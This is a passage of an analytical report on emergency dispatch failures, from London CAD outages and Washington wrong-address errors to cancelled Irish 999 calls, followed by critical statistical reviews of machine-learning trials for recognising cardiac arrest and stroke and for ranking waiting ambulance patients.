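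This does not prove that nobody was harmed. The report came out in February 1993, so it could not cover later inquests, and it is often hard to establish whether earlier treatment would have saved a patient. The inquiry team accepted that the service had often responded too slowly. There is strong evidence of severe delays but not of a death toll of 20 or any other number.

### New Year's Day 2017

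By 2017 the London Ambulance Service had a different CAD and was receiving 1.6 million calls a year. It normally received 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6am, but regularly more than 2,500 in those hours on New Year's Day. The service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes what happened when the CAD failed at 00:30 on 1 January 2017.

The cause was a software upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the system from properly emptying the database's "Recycle Bin", a store for deleted data. Under the heavy load just after midnight on New Year's Day, the process that managed the bin used up all the available computing capacity, and the CAD became too slow to use.

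Call-takers worked on paper for about six hours, using a card version of their usual triage system, but could not keep up. The service declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were busy too. It then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered and triaged 494 of them, while the London service still sent the ambulances. Those 494 calls were equal to at most a fifth of the calls London regularly gets in those hours.

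The CAD was available again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records into the computer while new calls kept arriving. Measuring only the computer's downtime would therefore understate how long the disruption lasted.

The reviews identified one patient who died after a possible delay in treatment. The patient was conscious and breathing when the call began, so the call-taker assigned the second-highest priority, Red 2. The service had too many urgent calls to send an ambulance to every Red 2 patient immediately. The call-taker stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient suddenly got worse. An ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. The London Ambulance Service attributed the possible delay to both the number of calls and the manual system, and left the coroner to determine the delay's effect.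 The reviews found no other significant effect on patients.

NHS England counted ten earlier unplanned CAD outages in London between December 2013 and November 2016, eight of which had no reported effect. In the other two, staff reported problems such as queuing calls, calls with no vehicle assigned and "ghost calls" in the system. PA Consulting found that the service had fewer outages than comparable organisations, but that it did not test and maintain the CAD regularly and lacked important technical expertise.

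Similar faults caused the 2017 outage and the crash of November 1992. Each time, a software change gradually used up the computer's capacity, over 18 months before the 2017 outage and over three weeks before the 1992 crash. A short test on the day of the change would probably have missed both faults. Continuous monitoring of memory and other resources, which the technical review in 2017 recommended, had a better chance of catching them.

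On the night of 26 April 2017 the service switched to paper to install updates to the CAD. The updates failed because nobody had tested them adequately with London's version of the software. Staff restored the old version and stayed on paper until 13:30, but the service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. Paper had failed at New Year, but this time staff had prepared for it and demand was normal. A successful drill at a quiet time is therefore weak evidence that a service would cope at its busiest.

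### Recent outages

Other services have had outages since, and some have lost more than the CAD. In October 2026, the CAD in Oakland, California, froze and displayed an error message. Dispatchers also lost all phone lines and the internet, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). A centre that cannot receive calls cannot rely on paper alone. *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026) reports that Oakland's police temporarily moved their 911 operations to the county sheriff's office.

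A month later, Vermont took its dispatch and records system offline after a security incident. *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident* (Putman, 2026) reported that nearly all the state's police forces use the system, as do many fire and ambulance services. London had needed its fallback only for hours, but about two weeks after Vermont's announcement, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) reported that officials were looking for a replacement system.

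In Washington DC, the 911 centre had 18 computer outages between December 2023 and early September 2024, according to Axios' *D.C. Council member tries to get a grip on 911 issues* (2024). Officials blamed a computer failure for delays in sending help to a five-month-old baby, who died in August 2024 after a cardiac arrest. Staff took 1 minute 20 seconds to answer the call and another 2 minutes 40 seconds to dispatch a response. The vehicle that took the baby to hospital arrived 17 minutes later. These times do not show how much of the delay the computer caused, or whether the baby would have survived without it.

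### Wrong addresses in Washington

A CAD system working normally can still send a crew to the wrong place, as in the I Street case. The Office of the D.C. Auditor's *District's 911 System* (2021), an audit by the consulting firm Federal Engineering, calls location the "one dominant issue" in the city's 911 calls. In a random sample of 72 top-priority calls from six dates, the firm found that call-takers had validated the location in 89%.

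A case from August 2020 shows that calling back to confirm an address, the usual safeguard, can fail. A delivery driver reported that a man had been shot in the ankle at 1724 Randolph Street NE. Police found nobody there, and two officers asked whether the address might be on Randolph Place NW. The dispatcher rang the driver back, and he gave the same wrong address. The officers went to Randolph Place anyway and found the victim. The driver's phone had been sending coordinates in the 1700 block of Randolph Place NW all along, but nobody had checked the address against them.

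The consultants' test calls suggested that the coordinates were generally accurate. Call-takers distrusted them partly because the centre's phone system was not set up to update a caller's position automatically during a mobile call, and because other windows could pop up in front of the map. The consultants recommended fixing the pop-up windows and requiring staff to use the location tools whenever a caller could not immediately give a precise address. The agency that runs the centre agreed that staff used the tools inconsistently, and said it had since connected a more accurate location service to the CAD.

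Better coordinates would not have helped in another case that month, because the caller was not with the victim and her phone could only have shown her own location. She rang to report that her daughter had been shot, but was unsure where her daughter was. Crews went to a church near a liquor store and a car wash. The correct address, 4.6 miles away, was also near a liquor store and a car wash, and crews began to arrive there about 13 minutes into the call.

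A wrong location can also stay in the CAD after a crew reports the right one. After a boat collision in August 2020, a dispatcher entered the wrong boathouse in the CAD. About fifteen minutes later the fireboat crew found the scene, gave its location and asked for more help. The dispatcher upgraded the incident to a water rescue but left the old address in place, so the extra crews also went to the wrong boathouse. They changed course only after the fireboat crew corrected the dispatcher again.

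### Cancelled calls in Ireland

Staff can also lose an incident by closing it too early. In Ireland, police control-room staff could cancel a 999 incident in the CAD system before anyone had dealt with it. The police then created no record in Pulse, their main database, and did not follow up the call, according to the Irish Examiner's *Cancelled 999 calls could have resulted in 'serious harm'*.

RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that staff had improperly cancelled more than 200,000 calls between January 2019 and October 2020, including over 3,000 about domestic violence. "Improperly" may overstate the problem, because the Irish Post's *Report says gardaí should have know limited circumstances* gives the same total for cancelled calls without describing them all as improper, and says the rules allowed staff to cancel in limited circumstances. A duplicate report, for example, may not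 need a second response, so the total cannot be read as a count of errors.

The Policing Authority, which oversees the Irish police, asked Derek Penman, a former chief inspector of constabulary in Scotland, to examine the cancellations. Penman (2022) reports in *Final Report on the Examination of the Garda Síochána review* that the police had classed 2,932 cancelled incidents as high risk. His team examined the 83 that the police had identified early on as potentially the most serious. In several, staff had handled the call very badly and the victim could have come to serious harm. The team found no actual harm, but could not rule it out where nobody had identified the caller or the possible victim.

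Some police officers had specifically asked control-room staff to cancel incidents; the cause was not a computer fault. Staff had received extensive training, and existing procedures should have caught unjustified cancellations. Penman's interim report concluded that supervisors either did not follow these procedures or followed them without effect. In a second set of calls, chosen to test everyday practice, Penman found little evidence that supervisors had checked the incidents. The police later introduced technical controls and new policies, but the calls in the study predate these changes and cannot show whether they worked.

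### Why there is no overall error rate

None of these investigations shows how often dispatch errors happen, and services do not agree on what to count. London had ten unplanned outages in about three years and Washington had 18 in nine months, but the figures are comparable only if both cities define an outage the same way. A count of outages might also miss the London failure of 26 October 1992, because the computer did not stop that day.

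The number of reported errors depends on how willing staff are to report them. Washington's 911 centre recorded 34 ambulances sent to wrong addresses in 2022, and 36 within the first three months of 2023. The centre's acting director, Heather McGaffin, said that staff had become more comfortable about reporting their mistakes, according to WTOP's *Aspiring DC 911 director encouraged by reports of more ambulances* (2023). It is unclear from the counts alone whether the rise reflects better reporting or more errors.

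The choice of measure makes an even larger difference. Washington dispatched 410,832 fire and ambulance calls in 2019 and 2020, or about 205,000 a year. At that volume, 34 wrong addresses would be about one in 6,000 calls. In the auditors' sample of 72 calls, staff had failed to validate the location in about one in nine. The first figure leaves out unreported errors, while the second counts skipped checks, most of which may have done no harm because the address was right. Because the sample was small, the true share of skipped checks could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%.

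Outsiders can find some errors that a service does not report, but they see only part of its work. By October 2025, Dave Statter, a safety advocate who listens to Washington's dispatch radio, had reported more than 40 incidents that year, including 26 wrong addresses. The city's police channels were encrypted when the auditors listened in 2021, so this method is likely to miss police errors. According to WTOP's *‘People’s lives are on the line’* (2025), the centre's online form for reporting errors now requires the caller's phone number. Someone who hears a mistake over the radio would not normally know that number.

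Internal investigations have been unreliable too. In 2023 the Office of the D.C. Auditor sharply criticised the centre for lack of transparency in its reports on individual incidents. In April 2026 the city's inspector general found that the centre still had no proper framework for identifying and managing operational risks in its 911 work, according to WTOP's *From staffing to training issues* (2026).

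Penman's team first selected 120 incidents for the second set of calls in Ireland, but the police could not find recordings for 42 of them, mainly because the callers had rung local stations that did not record calls. The team replaced these with other incidents. Even with all the original recordings, the proportion of bad calls in the sample would not have been an overall error rate, because the team had deliberately picked types of call in which it expected to find mistakes.

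## The Copenhagen trial of automatic cardiac arrest alerts

Copenhagen records its emergency calls and tracks what happens to the patients, so researchers there can count the cardiac arrests that call-takers miss. According to BloombergQuint's *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* (2018), these records attracted the Danish company Corti, whose founder had wanted to build a voice tool to help doctors make diagnoses. Corti used the recordings to train a machine learning model that warns call-takers during a call if the patient may be in cardiac arrest. Copenhagen tested these warnings in the randomised trial that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite.

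### From speech to alert

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the model's two steps. Speech recognition transcribes the call, and a classifier then estimates from the transcript how likely a cardiac arrest is. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, the transcript includes both the call-taker's questions and the caller's answers.

The model recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far, as Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed. The probability might rise when he says she does not respond, fall when he says she is breathing, and rise again when he describes the breaths as snores. If the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears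 on the call-taker's main screen. In the trial, the alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the registry entry, Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's *machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*.

Corti trained the model on recordings labelled as arrests or other calls, and it learned which patterns of words went with each label. Nobody wrote rules for it, such as one that treats snoring as a bad sign, so a service has no rules to read in advance, as it does with a protocol. The alert also gave no reasons, so a call-taker could not tell whether it was based on a description of the breathing or on something less relevant.

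### Results on recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the model on 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. Of these, 918 were about cardiac arrests, according to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. They left out arrests that happened in front of the ambulance crew and those in which someone had started CPR before the call. They tested the model only on recordings they had not used to train it.

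| | Model | Call-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model recognised 117 arrests that call-takers missed, and missed 10 that they recognised. In those 117 calls, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient (8.5%, against 1.8% of calls where the call-taker recognised the arrest), and the patient's consciousness was discussed less often (86.8% against 96.2%). Someone had also seen the patient collapse more often (61.4% against 48.7%). Blomberg and colleagues suggest that gasping, which is common just after a collapse, may have misled the call-takers.

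This test was easier than a live call would be. The model classified each call at the end of the recording, when a warning might come too late to help. By then the recording could also include the call-taker's instructions for chest compressions, an obvious clue to cardiac arrest. Those instructions cannot explain the 117 extra arrests, because call-takers had not recognised those arrests.

On recordings of calls that had ended years earlier, the model's miss rate was about 42% lower than the call-takers' rate. CORDIS's *artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a European Union page about the project, says that the software reduced the number of undetected arrests by 43%, but it had not helped anyone recognise an arrest during those calls. Whether it could do so depended on how call-takers responded to the alerts.

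### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and used the same model on live calls. Whenever the model flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, the alert appeared on the call-taker's screen. In the other, the system logged the time of the alert but didn't display it. Call-takers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

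The computer randomised 5,242 flagged calls. The researchers then checked each one against the cardiac arrest registry and removed false alarms, repeat calls about the same patient, calls from the police, and arrests in which CPR had begun before the call. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the call-taker | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
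| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Blomberg and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15, meaning that if alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in 15% of such trials. An ordinary two-sided test on the published counts gives about 23%, which leads to the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

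The researchers registered the trial only in August 2019, almost a year after it began. Late registration makes it harder to check whether researchers changed their main outcome after seeing some of the data. This matters less here than it would for a favourable result, because the alerts did not significantly improve recognition of cardiac arrest, the time to recognition or CPR instructions.

The main analysis covers only patients who were in cardiac arrest. It does not compare calls where a false alert was shown with calls where one was hidden, so it cannot show how many people received an unnecessary ambulance or needless compressions because of an alert.

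### Why most alerts were false

The model processed 169,049 calls during the trial, and 1,110 of them were about confirmed arrests that had happened before the crew arrived. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, almost the same as on the old recordings. These figures are enough to work out how many alerts were right:

- It flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, or about 944.
- The other 167,939 calls were not about arrests. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, or about 4,366.
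- It therefore produced about 5,310 alerts, of which 944 were correct. The positive predictive value was 944 divided by 5,310, or 17.8%.

Call-takers working without alerts had a specificity of 99.6%, only 2.2 points higher than the model's, but they wrongly suspected an arrest in about 670 calls, compared with 4,366 for the model. Their positive predictive value was 55.8%.

### Testing the explanations

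Blomberg and colleagues conclude that call-takers did not comply with the alerts. Alerts appeared in 318 arrests, and call-takers still failed to recognise 22 of them. At the miss rate in the group without alerts, they would have missed about 30. The best estimate is therefore that alerts prevented about 8 of 30 misses, although the true number could be zero. Call-takers do seem to have passed over many of the alerts that could have made a difference.

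Call-takers may have passed over alerts because so many were false. Of the 2,581 alerts that appeared on screen, 2,122 were false, so a call-taker who doubted an alert would usually have been right. But the whole centre received only about five alerts a day, so the number of alerts is unlikely to have overwhelmed call-takers. They may instead have had too little practice with alerts to learn when to trust them. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given call-takers more training, but do not report asking them why they passed over particular alerts. It is therefore unclear whether training, a more accurate model or a stated reason for each alert would have helped most.

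Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts were for patients who got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, perhaps because they had another life-threatening condition, so acting on those alerts would not have added responses. If call-takers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses. That is about three extra responses a day, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised, and would have raised the number of dispatches with lights and siren by 2.7%. Some services might accept that increase, but call-takers had to judge each alert without knowing whether it was one of the few that would help them recognise an arrest they would otherwise miss.

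The time advantage was also small. Call-takers who saw the alerts recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert in the other group. Even if they had acted on each alert immediately, they would have gained only about 20 seconds on average. Starting CPR that much earlier would be worthwhile, but the benefit would be difficult to detect in a trial of this size.

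Call-takers missed 54 of the 654 arrests, but they recognised another 186 without giving instructions for compressions, so recognition was not the main obstacle to CPR instructions either. Some of these callers may not have needed instructions, since 165 of the 654 were health care staff. Another 25 could not reach the patient. But an alert that reads only "Suspect cardiac arrest" cannot help when the call-taker already suspects one.

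The trial's design also limited how much improvement it could show. The researchers randomised only calls that the model had flagged, and call-takers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls without seeing the alert. The alert could therefore raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had based their sample size on a 10-point gain. That calculation required 712 calls, and they analysed 654.

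The assumption came from the roughly 10-point gap between the model and call-takers in the earlier study. That gap covered all arrests, including those the model did not flag. Among the arrests the model flagged in the 2014 recordings, call-takers had recognised about 85%, which left room for a gain of 15 points. That room had shrunk by more than a third by the time of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 90.5% to 93.5%, a trial would need about 1,300 confirmed arrests in each group.

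Call-takers may have done so well without alerts partly because of the trial itself. The computer randomised calls rather than call-takers, so the same call-taker could see an alert in one call and have it hidden in the next. Someone who learned from the alerts to listen for odd breathing would then do better in both groups, which would hide part of the benefit. Call-takers could also have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would have made them do worse in the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit. The trial had no group of call-takers who never used the system, so neither effect can be measured.

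The ceiling is the best explanation for why the trial could not have found the gain it was designed to detect, but it does not explain the whole result. The upper end of the confidence interval, 6.8 points, is below 9.5, so call-takers almost certainly did not act on all the useful alerts.

### Missing alerts

The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 74.7% of them because its servers lacked capacity and were often down. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected cardiac arrest calls and other calls evenly, so it should not have biased the comparison. They extended the trial to make up for the unprocessed calls.

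Downtime would matter much more to a service that used such a tool every day. A model that recognises 85.0% of arrests but runs on only 74.7% of calls would flag about 63% of all arrests, fewer than call-takers recognised on their own. Staff would also have to know when the system was down, or they might take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, examined the model's errors in the calls it processed. In 31% of the arrests it missed, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller reported that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. These problems also mislead call-takers, so the model was likely to fail in some of the calls where call-takers most needed help. The model had no information except the conversation, and could not detect gasping that the caller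 described as normal breathing.

Of the false alerts, 28% were about patients whom the caller reported as unconscious, and 13% were about people who had clearly been dead for too long to resuscitate. The model's training may have contributed to the second kind. In the 2019 study, Blomberg and colleagues labelled patients with signs of irreversible death as cardiac arrests if someone had tried to resuscitate them, but excluded these patients when measuring accuracy. The words used in such calls may be much the same whether or not anyone attempts resuscitation.

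In 2018, BloombergQuint reported that Copenhagen planned to use Corti on all its emergency hotlines if the trial succeeded. The trial found no significant benefit, but Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) report in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* that the city later put the cardiac arrest model into daily use. Their introduction cites the trial to support the claim that real-time feedback can improve recognition. Several of these researchers worked for Corti. In a review of research worldwide, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) still call for prospective tests in real services before such systems enter routine use.

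### A Swedish model on recorded calls

*Race against time*, Byrsell's doctoral thesis from Stockholm (2024), reports on a similar model in Sweden. The researchers trained it on 3,944 cardiac arrest calls and 39,888 other calls, then tested it on calls from 2018, including 851 cardiac arrests, according to ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024).

| | Model | Call-takers |
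|---|---|---|
| Recognised within one minute | 36% | 25% |
| Recognised at any time in the call | 86% | 84% |
| Median time to recognition | 72 seconds | 94 seconds |

The Swedish model was faster than call-takers, but it recognised few extra arrests. It found 52 that they had missed, but missed 38 others that they recognised. If call-takers had seen and acted on every alert, their recognition rate would have risen by about 6 percentage points, compared with almost 13 in the same calculation for the 2014 Copenhagen recordings. The Swedish model would therefore have to help mainly by speeding up recognition. When both recognised an arrest, the model was on average 28 seconds faster, which is close to the lead that made no measurable difference in Copenhagen.

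### Alerts for stroke

Stroke recognition may have more room for improvement than cardiac arrest recognition, because call-takers miss strokes more often. Wenstrup and colleagues tested a stroke model on 344,030 calls made in 2021 to Copenhagen's medical helpline, which handles less urgent problems than the 112 emergency line. Only 757 calls, about 1 in 450, were about strokes. The model identified 63.0% of them, compared with 52.7% for call-takers, and produced fewer false alarms, with a positive predictive value of 24.9% compared with 17.1%.

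The figures depend partly on which calls the researchers included. They left 231,009 calls from that year out of the main test because call-takers had not recorded a diagnostic category for them. When they ran the model on these calls separately, its sensitivity fell to 48.3%.

The researchers also examined which words most influenced the model. The most influential was "ambulance", which occurred in 1,680 of the 1,897 calls that the model classified as strokes. Some others described symptoms, such as "double vision" and "slurred speech". The helpline rarely sends ambulances, so the word "ambulance" may show that the call-taker already suspected something serious. Wenstrup and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to copy the call-taker's judgement. A useful test would be to measure how many strokes the model can recognise from the part of the call before anyone mentions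 an ambulance.

*Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, a review, cites an estimate from another Danish study that the speech recognition system used for cardiac arrests could increase stroke detection by 61%. Wenstrup and colleagues measured an improvement of about 20% on the helpline. Neither figure measures what call-takers would achieve with live alerts.

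A Norwegian model also uses patients' medical records. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined two estimates of the probability of stroke for callers in Bergen, one from a transcript of the call and the other from hospital records and prescriptions. If a caller reports only dizziness, for example, the records could show that the patient has had a stroke before, which the call-taker may not have time to ask about.

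The researchers tested this model on 2,980 patients, 684 of whom had strokes, using cross-validation, in which they repeatedly trained the model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest. Sensitivity was 80.6%, specificity 79.6% and positive predictive value 54.1%. Iversen and colleagues write that the model appears to perform better than the Danish one, but warn that the sample was small and that they have not tested the model on data from elsewhere.

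The comparison with the Danish model is weaker than these cautions suggest. The Norwegian model wrongly flagged 20.4% of patients without strokes, compared with 0.4% for the Danish model. A model whose threshold is low enough to raise nearly 50 times as many false alarms should find more strokes. The positive predictive value looks high only because the researchers deliberately included many stroke patients (23% of the sample).

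Bergen had about 650 strokes a year in 2018 and 2019, and its centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year. If about 1 call in 100 concerned a stroke, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 4%, and the centre would get more than 11,000 false alerts a year, or about 31 a day. Iversen and colleagues did not look for the best threshold. A higher one could reduce the false alerts, but it would also miss more strokes.

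The choice of years may also be a problem. About half of the stroke calls came from 2019 and the rest from 2022, while all the calls without strokes came from 2022. If the recordings or records differed between the two years, the model could have learned to recognise the year as well as the illness. The centre's call-handling system had not changed, which makes this less likely but still possible. A test on consecutive calls from a single later year would avoid the problem and give a realistic number of false alerts.

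The researchers also looked at 14 strokes that Bergen's call-takers had missed and 41 calls in which they had wrongly suspected one. The model recognised 9 of the 14 strokes when it used medical records with the transcript, compared with 6 when it used the transcript alone. It ruled out stroke in only 9 of the 41 false alarms, and the medical records did not improve that result. These samples are too small to estimate how often the model would correct a call-taker's mistake.

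Iversen and colleagues have not yet compared the model with call-takers across the whole sample. In earlier work, they measured call-takers' sensitivity for stroke as 63.4% when counting only protocol codes, but 76.8% when also looking for other signs that the call-taker suspected a stroke. The model's 80.6% would therefore look like a large or a small improvement depending on which method was used for the call-takers.

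## The Swedish trial of risk scores for waiting patients

The Copenhagen alert concerned one patient and appeared while the call-taker was still questioning the caller. A trial in two Swedish regions, known as MADLAD, tested machine learning at a later stage, when one ambulance comes free and a dispatcher has to choose which of two or more waiting patients gets it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*.

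The regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, have about 499,000 inhabitants and at most 32 ambulances on duty. In each dispatch centre, two or three nurses take the calls and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The nurses use rule-based protocol software to give each patient priority 1 (an ambulance with lights and siren) or priority 2 (an ambulance without them), or to refer the patient elsewhere. The centres usually keep an ambulance free for the next priority 1 call, so shortages mostly affect priority 2 patients. The trial covered only adults in this group, and their median age was 77. Many such patients have vague symptoms, so the protocol does little to help the dispatcher choose between them.

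### How the tool ranks two patients

The researchers had tested an earlier version of the tool on old records. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, measured its accuracy with the concordance index. This is the probability that a patient with a given outcome received a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For death within two days, the index was 0.66 for the nurses' priorities and 0.79 for the model. For intensive care or death in hospital, the figures were 0.57 and 0.70.

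That version predicted only hospital outcomes, which can be a poor guide to who needs an ambulance. The version in the trial mainly predicts what the ambulance crew will find and do.

The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. Of its 2,367 input variables, 861 pair a protocol question with its answer, and 1,432 are words or two-word phrases from the notes that staff type. The other 74 cover the type of call, the patient's age and sex, the place and the time. The model ignores word order beyond two-word phrases. It can treat "no fever" as a phrase, but in "no cough or fever" nothing directly links "no" to "fever".

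The model estimates the probability of four outcomes and combines them into one score with weights of 4:2:1:1. The table gives invented predictions for two calls that come in ten minutes apart, one about a man of 81 with a fever who has become weak and the other about a woman of 58 with severe back pain. The predictions are in standard deviations above or below the average patient, a scale the 2019 version used to make the different outcomes comparable.

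| Predicted outcome | Weight | Man, 81 | Woman, 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew finds a problem with airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Crew drives to hospital with lights and siren | 2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Crew gives treatment or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days | 1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | | +0.40 | +0.06 |

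The man ranks first. With equal weights the woman would rank first, scoring 0.30 to his 0.25, because she is much more likely to need treatment from the crew, in her case strong painkillers. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about which kinds of need matter most.

The dispatcher ticks both patients on the dispatch screen and presses a button marked "predict". A marker appears beside the man's name, red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The researchers set the cutoff so that about half of all comparisons would produce a red marker. The dispatcher can click the marker for more detail before conferring with the nurses who took the calls and deciding which patient gets the ambulance. The trial's registry entry, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch*, describes staff as "encouraged but not required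 to comply".

The researchers judged the decision by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs. Suppose the crew finds that the man is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 94%, a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 95 (1 point each). His NEWS is 5. If the woman's only abnormal sign is a pulse of 96, her NEWS is 1, and sending the first ambulance to the man was correct.

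### Design and result

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, and the second centre joined in June 2024. When a dispatcher pressed the button, the computer calculated the ranking and, at random, either showed it or hid it. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases in which another factor would determine the choice, such as distance, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or a gap of more than 30 minutes between calls.

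Dispatchers entered 1,845 situations. The researchers removed 350, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another comparison with the same patients before sending an ambulance. They removed another 250 because a patient opted out after receiving a letter about the study. This left 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients.

| | Ranking shown | Ranking hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
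| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| First ambulance went to the patient the tool ranked highest | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median dispatch time for the patient sent the first ambulance | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Median time from pressing the button to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the ranking as without it (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The tool led to one more correct choice in about every 17 situations. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by about 7 percentage points without the ranking and by nearly 13 with it.

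The researchers did not decide to analyse dispatch times until after the trial, so the finding of faster decisions needs confirmation. Decisions may have been faster because the ranking helped dispatchers settle some close choices. Dispatchers may also have spent less time conferring with the nurses, which would weaken the main check on a wrong ranking. The trial has no data on those conversations.

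### When dispatchers overruled the tool

Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to someone other than the top-ranked patient in 19.1% of the situations where they saw the ranking, or about 126 of 660. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the tool, about 26 more than they actually made. On balance, then, overruling the tool made the results worse as measured by NEWS. Some decisions to overrule it may still have been sensible, because a nurse can know that a patient is in severe pain, or frightened and alone, and neither affects NEWS.

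The confidence colour was informative, but dispatchers seem to have made little use of it. The top-ranked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red comparisons and 67.4% of orange ones, yet dispatchers followed the tool almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had followed every red ranking and made the same choices as before in orange cases, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as high as with full compliance. A service could therefore leave the uncertain cases to its staff without losing much accuracy, although the calculation does not show how well dispatchers would choose unaided, because they had seen the orange rankings and usually followed them.

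Compared with dispatchers, the tool more often prioritised patients with breathing difficulty, patients with fever or infection, and elderly patients with general complaints. The first two groups are likely to have a high NEWS, which gives points for fast breathing, low oxygen and an abnormal temperature. Knowing that a patient had fever or breathing difficulty still helped to predict NEWS after the researchers accounted for the tool's score, so the model had not made full use of that information. They found no similar effect for age or sex.

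### How secure the result is

The evidence of a benefit is weak. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with repeated random estimates. They report that changing only the random number generator's starting number can move the result across the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but it still made the trial smaller. The original target was probably too low as well. The researchers expected accuracy to rise from 65.3% to 70.3% and calculated that 1,500 situations would give them an 80% chance of detecting this. By a standard calculation, the chance was only about 55%, and reaching 80% would have taken about 2,700 situations. Small trials that reach statistical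 significance also tend to overestimate the effect.

Dispatchers knew whether they had received a ranking, and some may have tried again when they had not. Comparing the same patients again gave the same assignment, but a dispatcher could get a new one by adding another patient. Of the 350 excluded situations, the computer had first assigned 200 to the group without the ranking, more than chance would readily explain. If dispatchers were more likely to try again when the choice was difficult, the exclusions left the group without the ranking with easier choices, and the trial would understate the benefit. Other motives could have had the opposite effect. Spangler and colleagues consider serious bias unlikely because the patients in the two groups were similar, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

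The researchers counted any choice as correct when the patients had the same NEWS. These ties must have made up at least 11% of situations, since a random choice between two patients without a tie would be correct no more than half the time. If 11% of situations in each group were ties, accuracy in the rest was about 64% with the ranking and 58% without. Counting ties as correct therefore raises the measured accuracy of both groups but does not cause the difference between them.

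The choice of NEWS as the measure of need matters more. The researchers argue that it gives the tool no unfair advantage, because the model learned to predict other outcomes. But they chose the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the tool's score behave like NEWS in earlier data, while the dispatchers were trying to find the patient with the greatest need. Part of the improvement may therefore mean only that the dispatchers' choices agreed more with NEWS. At the first centre, the tool had a similar effect when the researchers instead ranked patients by a combination of the four outcomes (69.6% correct with the tool and 63.0% without), but the model had learned to predict those same outcomes.

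Neither measure shows whether patients did better. A high NEWS signals danger, but the trial did not test whether sending these patients the first ambulance prevented deaths or deterioration. Sending it to one patient also leaves another waiting, and the median dispatch time for all patients was 45 minutes in both groups.

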